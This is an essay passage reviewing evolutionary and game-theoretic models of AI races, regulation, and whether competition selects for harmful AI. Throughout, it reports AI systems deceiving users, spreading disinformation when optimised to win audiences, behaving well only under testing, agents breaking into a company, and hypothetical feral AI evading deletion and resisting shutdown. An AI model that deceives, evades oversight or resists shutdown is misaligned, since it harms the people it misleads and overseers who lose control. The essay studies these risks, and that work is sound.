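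### Users and regulators with interests of their own

All these models assume that whoever enforces the rules does so reliably. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, because a government may delegate enforcement to private auditors who save money by doing it badly. The paper models three populations. Users choose whether to adopt an AI system, developers choose whether to comply with safety rules, and regulators choose whether to enforce the rules or cut corners. Members of each population copy whoever in it does better.

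The table gives the payoffs when a user adopts the system. It uses the published values for cheap regulation and assumes that unsafe AI harms the user slightly.

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| safe | cuts corners | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| unsafe | enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| unsafe | cuts corners | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

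If users do not adopt, nobody earns anything, but safe developers and enforcing regulators still pay their costs of 0.5. Write x for the share of users who adopt, y for the share of developers who are safe and z for the share of regulators who enforce. A developer gains by complying when:

u × x × z > c_P

Here the penalty u is 1.5 and the cost of safety c_P is 0.5, so the product of x and z must exceed one third. Users gain by adopting if more than about 9% of developers are safe, but regulators always earn more by cutting corners. Enforcement therefore dies out, and a heavier penalty for developers does not help because nobody imposes it.

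One remedy is for the government to pay regulators a reward, b_fo, for each unsafe developer they catch. With c_R as the cost of enforcement and v as the cost of punishing someone, regulators then gain by enforcing when:

x × (1 − y) × (b_fo − v) > c_R

The factor 1 − y makes enforcement rise and fall in cycles. When all developers are safe, regulators have nobody to catch, so they stop enforcing. Developers then return to unsafe work, and enforcement becomes worthwhile again. Alalawi and colleagues found such cycles in their equations. If b_fo − v is 1.5 and all users adopt, an average of two thirds of developers comply and one third of regulators enforce over a cycle.

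The other remedy relies on users. If they know the regulators' record and adopt AI only under a regulator that enforces, a lax regulator loses the income of b_R = 4 that adoption brings. Regulators then gain by enforcing when:

b_R × x + (b_fo − v) × x × (1 − y) > c_R

The first term remains even when every developer is safe, so enforcement can last. Once all users adopt conditionally and all developers comply, the condition is that enforcement costs less than 4. In the simulations, trust and safety spread when enforcement cost 0.5. When it cost 5, conditional trust did not bring lasting safety, and where even unsafe AI had some value to users, fewer of them adopted it.

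Users can rarely judge a regulator by themselves, so *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators, who act as informal regulators when they choose to investigate developers. *Trust or Check?* (2026) concerns repeated dealings between users and developers, and defines trust as reduced monitoring. Trust in this sense can be dangerous, because a company whose users have stopped checking can shift more of the risk onto them.

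### People and language models as players

In all of these models, players choose their strategies by imitating others. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had pairs of real people choose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but each one added to the player's own risk of loss. The groups differed only in the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. For s = 1.5, the formulas for the short race would place these levels in the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones, respectively.

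Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that unsafe play depended not only on players' attitudes to risk but also on their own early choices, their opponent's behaviour and their fear of falling behind. In the original race game, by contrast, no strategy depends on who is ahead. The result is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. If the result carries over to companies, a close race could lead to unsafe work even when the risk of disaster is high enough to deter a developer who only compares payoffs. However, the players were individuals in a laboratory game, while a company's decisions also involve managers, investors and lawyers.

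In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the game of users, developers and regulators. In each game, three copies of the same model played the three roles without communicating. They received a description of the choices and payoffs and played either once or for ten rounds. The table compares the results of the single-round games with the evolutionary predictions.

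| Do users know the regulators' record? | Evolutionary prediction | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | users adopt unsafe AI if it still has some value to them | mostly no adoption, although regulators often enforced | like GPT-4o if enforcement was cheap; adoption and safety if it was costly |
| yes, and enforcement is cheap | adoption and safety | adoption and safety | no adoption, no safety |
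| yes, and enforcement is costly | no lasting safety | more adoption and safety than predicted | no adoption, no safety |

Giving users information about regulators, which Alalawi and colleagues consider vital, made users played by GPT-4o more trusting and those played by Mistral Large less trusting. Repeating the game, which often helps cooperation in other games, did not have a consistent effect either. Over ten rounds, developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so, while those played by Mistral Large became less cooperative at first and then recovered.

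Buscemi and colleagues also gave the models personalities, such as a cautious user or an aggressive developer, in games where users were informed and enforcement reduced the regulator's payoff only slightly. With either model, most of these games ended with no adoption by users and unsafe development. They offer the hypothesis, for others to test, that the models' choices reflected both the payoffs and attitudes to AI companies and regulators in their training data. Poor arithmetic could also explain some of the departures from theory. Both models are now much less capable than the best available.

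*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports a more careful test, with seven language-model endpoints in races of two to five players. Before interpreting any moves, the study checked whether each model could recall the rules, keep track of the race and calculate payoffs, and whether it played the same way under different descriptions of the same task. The study then compared the models' play with evolutionary predictions and published data on people.

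In these checks, supplying correct arithmetic or changing the answer format could alter a model's later moves even though the rules stayed the same. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play also differed in how they responded to an opponent or to their position in the race. The evolutionary theory predicts that more competitors make unsafe work more likely to win a short race, but in the races with three to five players, the effect of adding competitors depended on the model.

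A language model in such a game has no investors and loses nothing in a disaster. A hundred runs of one model are also a poor substitute for a hundred companies, because they share the same training and so many of the same tendencies. If rewording the game changes the model's choices, those choices are weak evidence about how companies respond to incentives. The experiments are more useful for finding ambiguities in a game before people play it and for predicting how the models themselves behave. Such predictions could become important if companies or governments let AI agents advise them on regulation, a possibility that Buscemi and colleagues raise.

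### Developers' conduct in 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to pledge that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's policy resembles the conditional strategy in the race game, which is to be safe until the rival is not. The match is loose, because the conditional developer responds to how safely its rival works, while the policy refers to how close the rival is. The policy is closer to the fear of falling behind that Fernández Domingos and Han found in their players. In the models, conditional developers can sustain safety in a long race but do not change the outcome of a short one, so there is little reason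 to expect such a policy to keep a short race safe.

OpenAI and Anthropic both showed some caution over the summer. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had given up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

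A developer that always skips safety would have done none of this. But the pauses followed security incidents or worrying tests, which may have raised the companies' own estimates of the risk. In the race game, p_r is fixed and developers learn only by observing one another's payoffs, so the model cannot represent a company that becomes cautious after a near miss. A pause of a few weeks may also put a company only slightly behind if the race lasts for years.

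On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). These commitments look more like the pledges in Han, Lenaerts and colleagues' model than like the original race. The model also assumes that a company soon finds out if its rival has broken an agreement, and embedded evaluators could make that true.

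The pledges became broader on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's report, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (September 2026), describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Pledges worked in the simulations because players who broke them lost speed, and the accord imposes no such penalty, though customers or investors might punish a company that breaks it.

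Whether an unenforceable pledge can hold depends on the risk, p_r. In the short race with s = 1.5, a believable pledge is enough only if p_r is above 0.67. Nobody knows the value of p_r, so the accord could be sufficient or useless.

Any such comparison between the models and the companies is an interpretation. Nobody has measured s or p_r for an AI developer, and the result depends heavily on both. If skipping safety makes a company 10% faster, the dilemma zone of the short race covers disaster probabilities from about 0.09 to 0.70. If it makes the company three times as fast, the zone covers 0.67 to 0.89. At a probability of 0.5, the first company would be in the dilemma zone and the second would be in the innovation zone, where regulation is unnecessary in the model.

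The events of 2026 also provide little evidence about imitation, on which the evolutionary models depend. A better test would track how much companies spend on safety, and how long they test their systems, after a rival has visibly profited from doing less. If they cut back soon afterwards, and cut more when the rival earned more, that would support the race game. If they respond mostly to accidents and laws, the game would need different rules.

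## Does market competition select for harmful AI?

In the race game, developers copy one another's conduct. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, applies natural selection to the AI systems themselves. He argues that companies and armed forces will keep and copy the AI agents that best help them compete, and that these agents will tend to deceive people and gain power over them.

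### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in fitness. AI agents vary because companies adapt them to different tasks and armed forces want their own. They inherit traits because developers build new versions from old ones. Hendrycks argues that even systems trained from scratch inherit traits, since they reuse successful designs, data and training environments. Fitness differs because customers adopt some products more than others and rivals imitate the successful ones. In his example from existing software, users left the web browser Internet Explorer as it became slow and incompatible with many websites, while competitors imitated Google's Chrome.

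To show that none of this depends on genes, Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the change in z from original to copy. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and E is the average. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures changes during copying.

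Suppose that half the agents in a population break rules when it benefits them (z = 1) and the other half never do (z = 0). If each rule-breaker leaves 1.2 copies and each of the others leaves 1, selection raises the rule-breakers' share from 50% to 54.5%. Now suppose that developers also retrain the copies, and a tenth of the rule-breakers' copies stop breaking rules. The share then falls to 49.1%. The population meets Lewontin's conditions in both cases, so those conditions alone don't determine whether a trait becomes more common. That depends on whether selection for the trait outweighs what developers do to correct it.

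Hendrycks expects competition to make selection strong enough to produce harmful AI. He predicts that companies will hand decisions to AI agents because agents are cheaper and faster than employees, and that after months without an accident they will drop the checks as a waste of money. He also expects less responsible companies to replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent given the second instruction will generally do better because it has more options.

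He supports this with the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself chess by playing millions of games. Language models have picked up abilities, including dangerous ones, that their developers did not foresee. At each stage the systems could do more and people understood them less.

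The remaining premise is that selection tends to favour selfishness, by which Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads an individual's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the individual intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. Similarly, a company is less likely to keep using an AI agent it can easily switch off than one that has become part of its daily operations. Agents that merely seem useful, or that acquire money and influence, could have a similar advantage.

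Animals cooperate, but Hendrycks doubts that their reasons for doing so would apply to people and advanced AI. Reciprocity works while both sides have something to offer, but a much more capable AI would gain little from human help. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) compares our position to that of gorillas and predicts that the AIs themselves would win the AI race.

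| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| AI systems differ, developers reuse parts of earlier ones, and some systems spread more than others | observation |
| Companies and armed forces compete to use AI | observation |
| Leading AI systems have become harder to inspect since Deep Blue | observation, but competition may not be the only cause |
| Competition will outweigh safety measures | prediction |
| Selfish agents will leave more copies than agents that serve people | prediction, partly by analogy with animals |
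| The most influential AIs will deceive people and seek power | conclusion that needs both predictions |

Selection for deceit also requires the tendency to deceive to pass from one version of a system to the next. Developers clearly pass on what makes a system capable, but the observations, even where they are sound, do not show that this tendency carries over too.

In the 2023 paper, Hendrycks wrote that natural selection "may be a dominant force" and that global coordination could prevent it. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) went further and called some misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from what people want) "inevitable given natural selection". The more cautious 2023 claim fits the evidence better, because the Price equation alone can't predict how hard developers will work against a harmful trait.

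### Cowen's request for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions without a formal model. He reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and asked whether any unpublished model supported this pessimism. Cowen saw no excuse for not using a model, since biology and economics have plenty of suitable ones.

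Cowen wanted it to include two things. One was that people, at least at first, copy and recommend AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some buyers may want a ruthless AI, but few employers look for ruthless assistants. The other was that people can write contracts for AIs. Economists call the person who commissions work the principal and whoever does it the agent. If an agent is risk-neutral, caring only about its average payoff, the principal can charge it a fixed fee and let it keep everything its work earns. The agent then has no reason to shirk. A risk-averse agent would shirk somewhat, and one that did no work would lose its funding, so selection would act against it.

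A few lines are enough to formalise the point about pleasing people. Take two types of assistant, one that admits its mistakes and one that hides them. Hiding mistakes makes an assistant more attractive, so it leaves 1 + g copies for every copy of the honest type. But in each generation, buyers find out a share d of the deceptive assistants and discard them. The deceptive type spreads when:

(1 + g)(1 − d) > 1, which simplifies to d < g/(1 + g)

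If g is 0.1, deceptive AI spreads as long as buyers detect the deception less than one time in eleven. At a detection rate of 5%, it would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 104 generations, but at 20% it would die out. Cowen's assumption therefore does not settle whether he or Hendrycks is right, because the outcome depends on how often buyers can tell that an AI has deceived them.

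Cowen's contracts have a similar problem. A principal can reward only the results it can measure, and an agent that hides its mistakes will still collect the reward. The fixed-fee contract also assumes that the AI cares about payment and can cover its own losses. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) has since offered a formal theory that partly answers Cowen, although it focuses on AIs that design their successors rather than on buyers.

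### Domesticated machines

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025) accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfish AI follows. They point out that the conditions are a bare minimum, which many different processes satisfy. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how accurately individuals reproduce and how much their success depends on their own features rather than luck. Animals that reproduce sexually lie near the corner of this space where typical Darwinian populations sit, while most computer viruses lie well away from it because they multiply without mutating.

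The table shows the dimensions on which Boudry and Friederich expect AI to differ most from typical Darwinian evolution.

| Dimension | Typical Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| variation | random and mostly small | often deliberate, with some complete redesigns |
| inheritance | from one or a few parents | also from rivals and older, unrelated systems |
| selection | blind | by developers, buyers and regulators |

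They argue that natural selection is weaker where developers borrow freely from one another, because borrowing mixes the lines of descent. But borrowing can also help harmful traits spread. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated bacteria, so resistance spreads faster than it could through descent alone. If a training method made systems both more profitable and more deceptive, companies that copied it from each other would spread the deception too.

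Boudry and Friederich rely most on the last row of the table. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Present AI systems are fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. For example, developers built GPT-5, and it did not evolve from altered copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild.

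Domestication can reverse the usual effect of selection. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. Dog breeding involves variation, inheritance and differences in fitness, yet the selfish animals leave fewer offspring. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad one, which includes breeding, to show that AI is subject to natural selection, and then predicts the selfishness that blind selection tends to produce. Hendrycks had set the difference aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether an AI will be selfish.

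Breeders can also select for dangerous traits. People have bred some dogs for aggression, and an army could do the same with AI that finds and kills enemies. Boudry and Friederich state that "domesticated" does not mean "safe".

#### What buyers select for

Companies choose their products under market pressure, so the domestication argument also depends on buyers and regulators rewarding the right traits. An article in Human Progress argues that at present they mostly do. Customers want friendly and accurate chatbots, and a company whose chatbot encourages suicide has a strong incentive to fix it. That incentive works only once somebody notices the behaviour, which may be after it has done harm.

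Boudry and Friederich cite aviation as a case where competition and safety improved together. Passengers prefer safe airlines, so airlines advertise their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Boudry and Friederich also cite nuclear power, which now causes very few deaths for the energy it generates, although critics once predicted that competition would make reactors more dangerous.

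Aviation and nuclear power show that competition does not always erode safety, which is all that Boudry and Friederich claim. They are weak evidence about the effect of competition by itself, because both industries have strict regulators and companies in both can be sued over accidents. Plane crashes are also hard to hide, and they harm the airline's own customers. AI can harm people who are not customers of the company using it, and they may never learn that an AI was involved.

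Boudry and Friederich themselves discuss two further differences: general-purpose AI can fail in far more ways than a reactor, and engineers understand its inner workings less well. They reply that tests across many uses expose an AI to many deliberate selection pressures, and that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genes. But breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. These accidents show that people who control reproduction can still select for a harm they haven't noticed, although this is hardly blind selection for selfishness, as Boudry and Friederich say.

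#### Could an AI fake docility?

A sufficiently intelligent AI might work out which traits its developers select for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would need selfish aims before it had a reason to pretend, so the pretence cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They add that to count as evolution by natural selection, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

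The reply works against an AI that schemes, but selection can favour a misleading trait even when nobody intends to deceive. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models beliefs with two separate properties: their score on an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as people want, and their real effect. Under some methods of selection, repeated testing can spread deceptive beliefs to every member of the population. It is enough that some harmful beliefs happen to score well and that developers keep the models with the best scores.

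This makes the quality of the tests crucial. If they catch most harmful traits, repeated testing will make a population safer, but the harmful traits that remain will mainly be ones the tests can't detect. Those traits can come to dominate the population if they also score better than harmless ones. The *International AI Safety Report* found that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes this more plausible because a model could behave well only when tested.

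#### The concession about feral AI

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one situation. AI systems that had "gone feral", copying themselves without human supervision as computer viruses do, could evolve by natural selection if they also had a source of variation. After many generations of competition for computing power and money, they might resist being switched off. Someone might set up such a competition on purpose, or it might start by accident.

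They add that highly intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. This would remove Hendrycks's reason for expecting selfishness, but it would not put people back in control. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry argues that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and who controls them. He also disputed this point with three proponents of the evolvable-AI warning in *PNAS* that year.

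### When pleasing users does harm

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel goes further than Boudry and Friederich. He argues that living things care about survival because they constantly have to maintain themselves, and any that failed to do so died out. A language model, by contrast, produces text for people and takes its goals from their prompts. In his view, the selection that does occur favours models that people find useful, which makes them submissive, or even sycophantic, rather than dominant.

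Heylighen also expects models to absorb ordinary morality from the text they learn from. In his example, a model asked to maximise paperclip production would not propose using human bodies as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that answer plausible. He concludes that unethical answers are so improbable that models will not give them. OpenAI's agents provided a counterexample in the summer of 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face. An agent that has been trained further with rewards for results, and that uses tools to work through a long task, can evidently do things its users would not approve of, whether or not it has a drive to survive.

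Sycophancy pleases users but can also harm them. Hendrycks warned that people who train an AI by rewarding answers they believe to be true will also reward false answers that match their own mistakes. Heylighen also accepts that a chatbot can harm users by pleasing them, for instance by encouraging their delusions. Buyers can correct this only if they notice the harm and connect it with the product, and a user who enjoys the flattery may instead recommend the chatbot to friends.

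In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers optimise language models to win over an audience. They simulated settings in which models competed for customers, votes or attention on social media.

| Setting | Gain | Harmful behaviour that rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
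| social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The harmful behaviour appeared even when El and Zou explicitly told the models to stay truthful. Disinformation nearly tripled, rising by 188.6%, but the total could still be small if the starting amount was low. The audiences were also simulated, and real customers might punish a false claim after buying the product. Still, the results contradict the idea that competition to please people automatically favours honesty.

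In elections and on social media, much of the damage from disinformation also falls on people other than those who rewarded it. A company may be very pleased with an AI that misleads customers or outwits competitors. In the calculation with the two assistants, such a buyer would have no reason to discard the deceptive one, so d would be close to zero however well the buyer understood what it was doing. Boudry and Friederich can still call that AI domesticated, since its owner controls its reproduction. But the people it harms have no part in selecting it, and only laws or liability would give the owner a reason to consider them.

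### Evolution in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the effect of market rules. In each round of a run, all 20 agents answered the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents all used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking turned off, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task. The initial prompts were variations on two sentences telling the agent that it worked for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit a number.

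Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency. In both markets, it received 100 units per round for submitting any answer. The accuracy market fined it 500 units for a wrong answer and charged nothing for tokens, the word fragments that make up a model's output. The token market charged 1 unit per token and did not fine wrong answers.

When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and the program replaced it. The program picked a parent at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation". The new agent inherited only the rewritten prompt. As a control, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition without money, where the program replaced two random agents each round with altered copies of other random agents.

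Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds. Generations overlapped, so 25 rounds were far fewer than 25 generations. The program replaced the agent in each of the 20 places about 2.4 times on average in the token market and the neutral condition, but only about 0.9 times in the accuracy market. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts knew the payment rule. The agents also had no memory and never learned how well they had done.

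| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per agent, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The evolved prompts show how this happened. Prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and check calculations, while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". A model that cannot write out its working makes more mistakes with large numbers, so accuracy collapsed in the token market, which did not reward it. Biologists call characteristics like accuracy and token use correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other. Their correlation across all 1,751 agents was 0.82.

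The neutral condition matters because rewriting the prompts could change the agents' behaviour even without selection. Accuracy rose by 29 points in that condition, though ten runs were too few to rule out chance. Part of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market may therefore come from the rewriting. Selection probably accounts for the rest, since accuracy ended well above that in the neutral condition, but the difference in token use between the two could be due to chance. The token market's result is more convincing because accuracy and token use both fell, while any change in the neutral condition was an increase. In eight of the token market's ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder.

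#### Which side the experiment supports

The accuracy market supports Boudry and Friederich. With a suitable reward, competition produced agents that did their job much better, and nothing suggested that they became deceptive or sought power. The token market supports Hendrycks's warning that competition can spread a harmful trait nobody asked for. Pilgrim and colleagues say the resulting agents, which kept costs low and gave useless answers, resemble Hendrycks's description of selfishness, although no agent was pursuing its own interest.

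Boudry and Friederich would call the agents in both markets domesticated rather than feral, because a program written by the researchers controlled all reproduction. Yet nobody had chosen inaccuracy. This resembles what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without meaning to. Pilgrim and colleagues also cite *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, a 2026 paper by Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao in *Philosophy of Science*. The token market fits that title because it produced a harmful result without selfish aims.

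A real customer would probably not keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market that prices both accuracy and token use, and their results allow a rough estimate of how large a fine for wrong answers would favor accuracy. If agents paid a fine of F per wrong answer and 1 per token, the average final agent from the accuracy market would pay 0.06F + 443 per round, and the one from the token market would pay 0.90F + 160. The accurate agent would pay less once F exceeds about 337. With a fine of 500, buyers would have to check about two thirds of the answers for the accurate agent to pay less. This compares only two averages, and intermediate agents might do better than either. Checking two thirds of the answers is easy for arithmetic, but for legal advice or a medical diagnosis it could cost as much as doing the work without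 AI.

#### What evolving prompts leave out

A new prompt can change a model's behavior but not its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the experiment can't show whether selection would weaken safety training or create new abilities. Developers who train a new model can make far larger changes and can also look for side effects and remove them, whereas nobody in the simulated market checked an agent's work and corrected its instructions.

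The agents also had no contact with one another. They could not trade, collude, mislead a customer or imitate a rival, which are the situations where Hendrycks expects deceit to be an advantage. Pilgrim and colleagues left out these interactions to rule out strategy as an explanation. They used a single model and a single type of task, after a pilot in which they adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the instruction for rewriting prompts.

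Selection was also unusually harsh. At the start, an average agent in either market lost more than 200 units a round and was likely to go bankrupt within about five rounds. A company with a mediocre AI product may survive for years on investors' money or loyal customers, so selection would be much weaker.

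## Evolvable AI: what if systems reproduce without human control?

In the simulated market, a program decided which agents to copy, and the researchers could stop it at any time. *Evolvable AI* (2026) examines what would happen if nobody had that control. Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry wrote the paper with AI researcher Luc Steels and published it in *PNAS* in April. They define evolvable AI as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution", and warn that it may soon emerge from current trends in AI development.

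The definition covers an agent's instructions, stored memories and tools as well as its model's weights. Any of these could vary and pass to its copies, as the prompts did in the simulated market.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In a breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control copying, whereas in an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and no human controls copying. The same trait can therefore lower fitness in one scenario and raise it in the other. A breeder would discard an agent that ignores shutdown commands, but in an open environment that agent would last longer and could leave more copies.

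Engineers have bred software since the 1960s with genetic algorithms, which generate variants of a design, keep those that score best on a test and vary them again. For the ecosystem scenario, Müller and colleagues draw on experiments such as Tierra, an artificial world where programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without anyone scoring them. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes the results. Some programs evolved into parasites that used other programs' code to reproduce, parasites of those parasites followed, and deception and arms races also appeared.

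Tierra is good evidence that copying, variation and shortage can produce selfish behaviour that nobody designed. But its first programs were short and written to copy themselves, and their environment supplied everything they needed to do so. The experiment therefore shows what can happen once AI systems reproduce by themselves with inherited variation, but provides little evidence about how close they are to that point.

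Müller and colleagues think that AI could evolve faster than living things. AI systems could pass on what they have learned, which animals cannot do, and could also improve their successors by design. Code sharing might speed up this evolution further. The researchers compare it to horizontal gene transfer, through which bacteria acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model might predict which function it needs to survive, then find and add code for it. A bacterium can't search for a gene in this way. The comparison works best for tools and prompts, which many different agents can use. Weights are harder to share because those trained for one network design usually don't fit another.

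### Why general intelligence is not required

Much of the debate about AI risk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks. Müller and colleagues call AGI an arbitrary threshold and think the more important one is the level of complexity at which AI systems can evolve to become still more complex. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), an article from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates the mammals it infects. An AI that copied itself efficiently could harm people without being hostile, because it would eventually use up resources they need.

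The rabies virus shows that a harmful organism can be simple, but its ability to manipulate mammals came from selection on a great many earlier viruses. A simple AI would need a comparable history, or a designer, before it could manipulate people in the same way.

The article also gives a reason to doubt that people can keep control of AI through selective breeding. Farmers mostly select for traits such as wool or milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive them or escape. Control also selects for the systems that best evade it, because they leave the most copies, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Müller and colleagues expect this to happen whenever control is imperfect.

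Suppose that 1,000 rogue programs each make five copies before defenders delete the original, and that defenders also delete 90% of the copies. Each program then leaves half a successor on average, so the population dies out after making about 10,000 copies in all. Now suppose that one copy in 10,000 is a variant that defenders delete only half the time. About one such variant will appear among those copies. If it survives, it will leave 2.5 successors on average, and its descendants are likely to spread.

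Imperfect control selects for variants that escape it, but the same calculation shows that it can still work if it ends the outbreak before such a variant appears. If defenders had started when there were only ten programs, the population would have made about 100 copies, and the chance of producing the variant would have been 1%.

### A major transition in evolution

Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith used the term "major transition" for a few events that changed how living things store and pass on information, or that joined separate organisms into a new kind of individual. Their examples include genes joining into chromosomes, microbes merging into complex cells, single cells giving rise to animals and plants, and the emergence of human societies with language. Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI could cause another major transition, in which AI would "replace or at least dominate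 humans".

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, by the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey, distinguishes changes in how information is passed on from transitions that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. AI lineages that evolved by themselves could change how information is passed on without creating such a unit. Rainey and Michael Hochberg, in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), consider a different outcome, in which people and AI become so dependent on each other that selection acts on them as one individual. The combination itself would have to vary, reproduce and pass on its traits, so heavy use of chatbots would not be enough. This could happen, for example, if children inherited their parents' AI systems along with their genes, and some combinations left more descendants than others. Such a process would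 take human generations, so it couldn't be the outcome Müller and colleagues fear will come soon.

### The dispute over how close the danger is

In July 2026, *PNAS* published a commentary by Boudry and a reply to it. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but called the paper's assessment of how near it is "overstated". He argued that people still breed AI systems as they breed domestic animals.

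#### Who does the selecting?

Müller and colleagues argue that some current methods are moving closer to the ecosystem scenario. Their most advanced example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It selects one, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. A better coding agent can in turn write better versions. Boudry replies that people chose the two sets of programming tasks that largely determine which agents have offspring, so the system fits the paper's own definition of a breeder scenario, even though the writing of variants is automated.

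The paper also objects that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public, and a platform or a criminal may select for traits very different from those the developer wanted. Boudry answers that medieval farmers also bred crops without central direction, and that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce one dominant type. He adds that if some breeders want an AI that attacks computers, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when tobacco companies design addictive cigarettes.

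This answers the claim that selection has become blind. But the result could still be dangerous, because only one of the many breeders has to produce a self-copying system and lose control of it. Boudry himself expects that feral AI will probably appear at some point, through accident or malice.

#### What breeders cannot see

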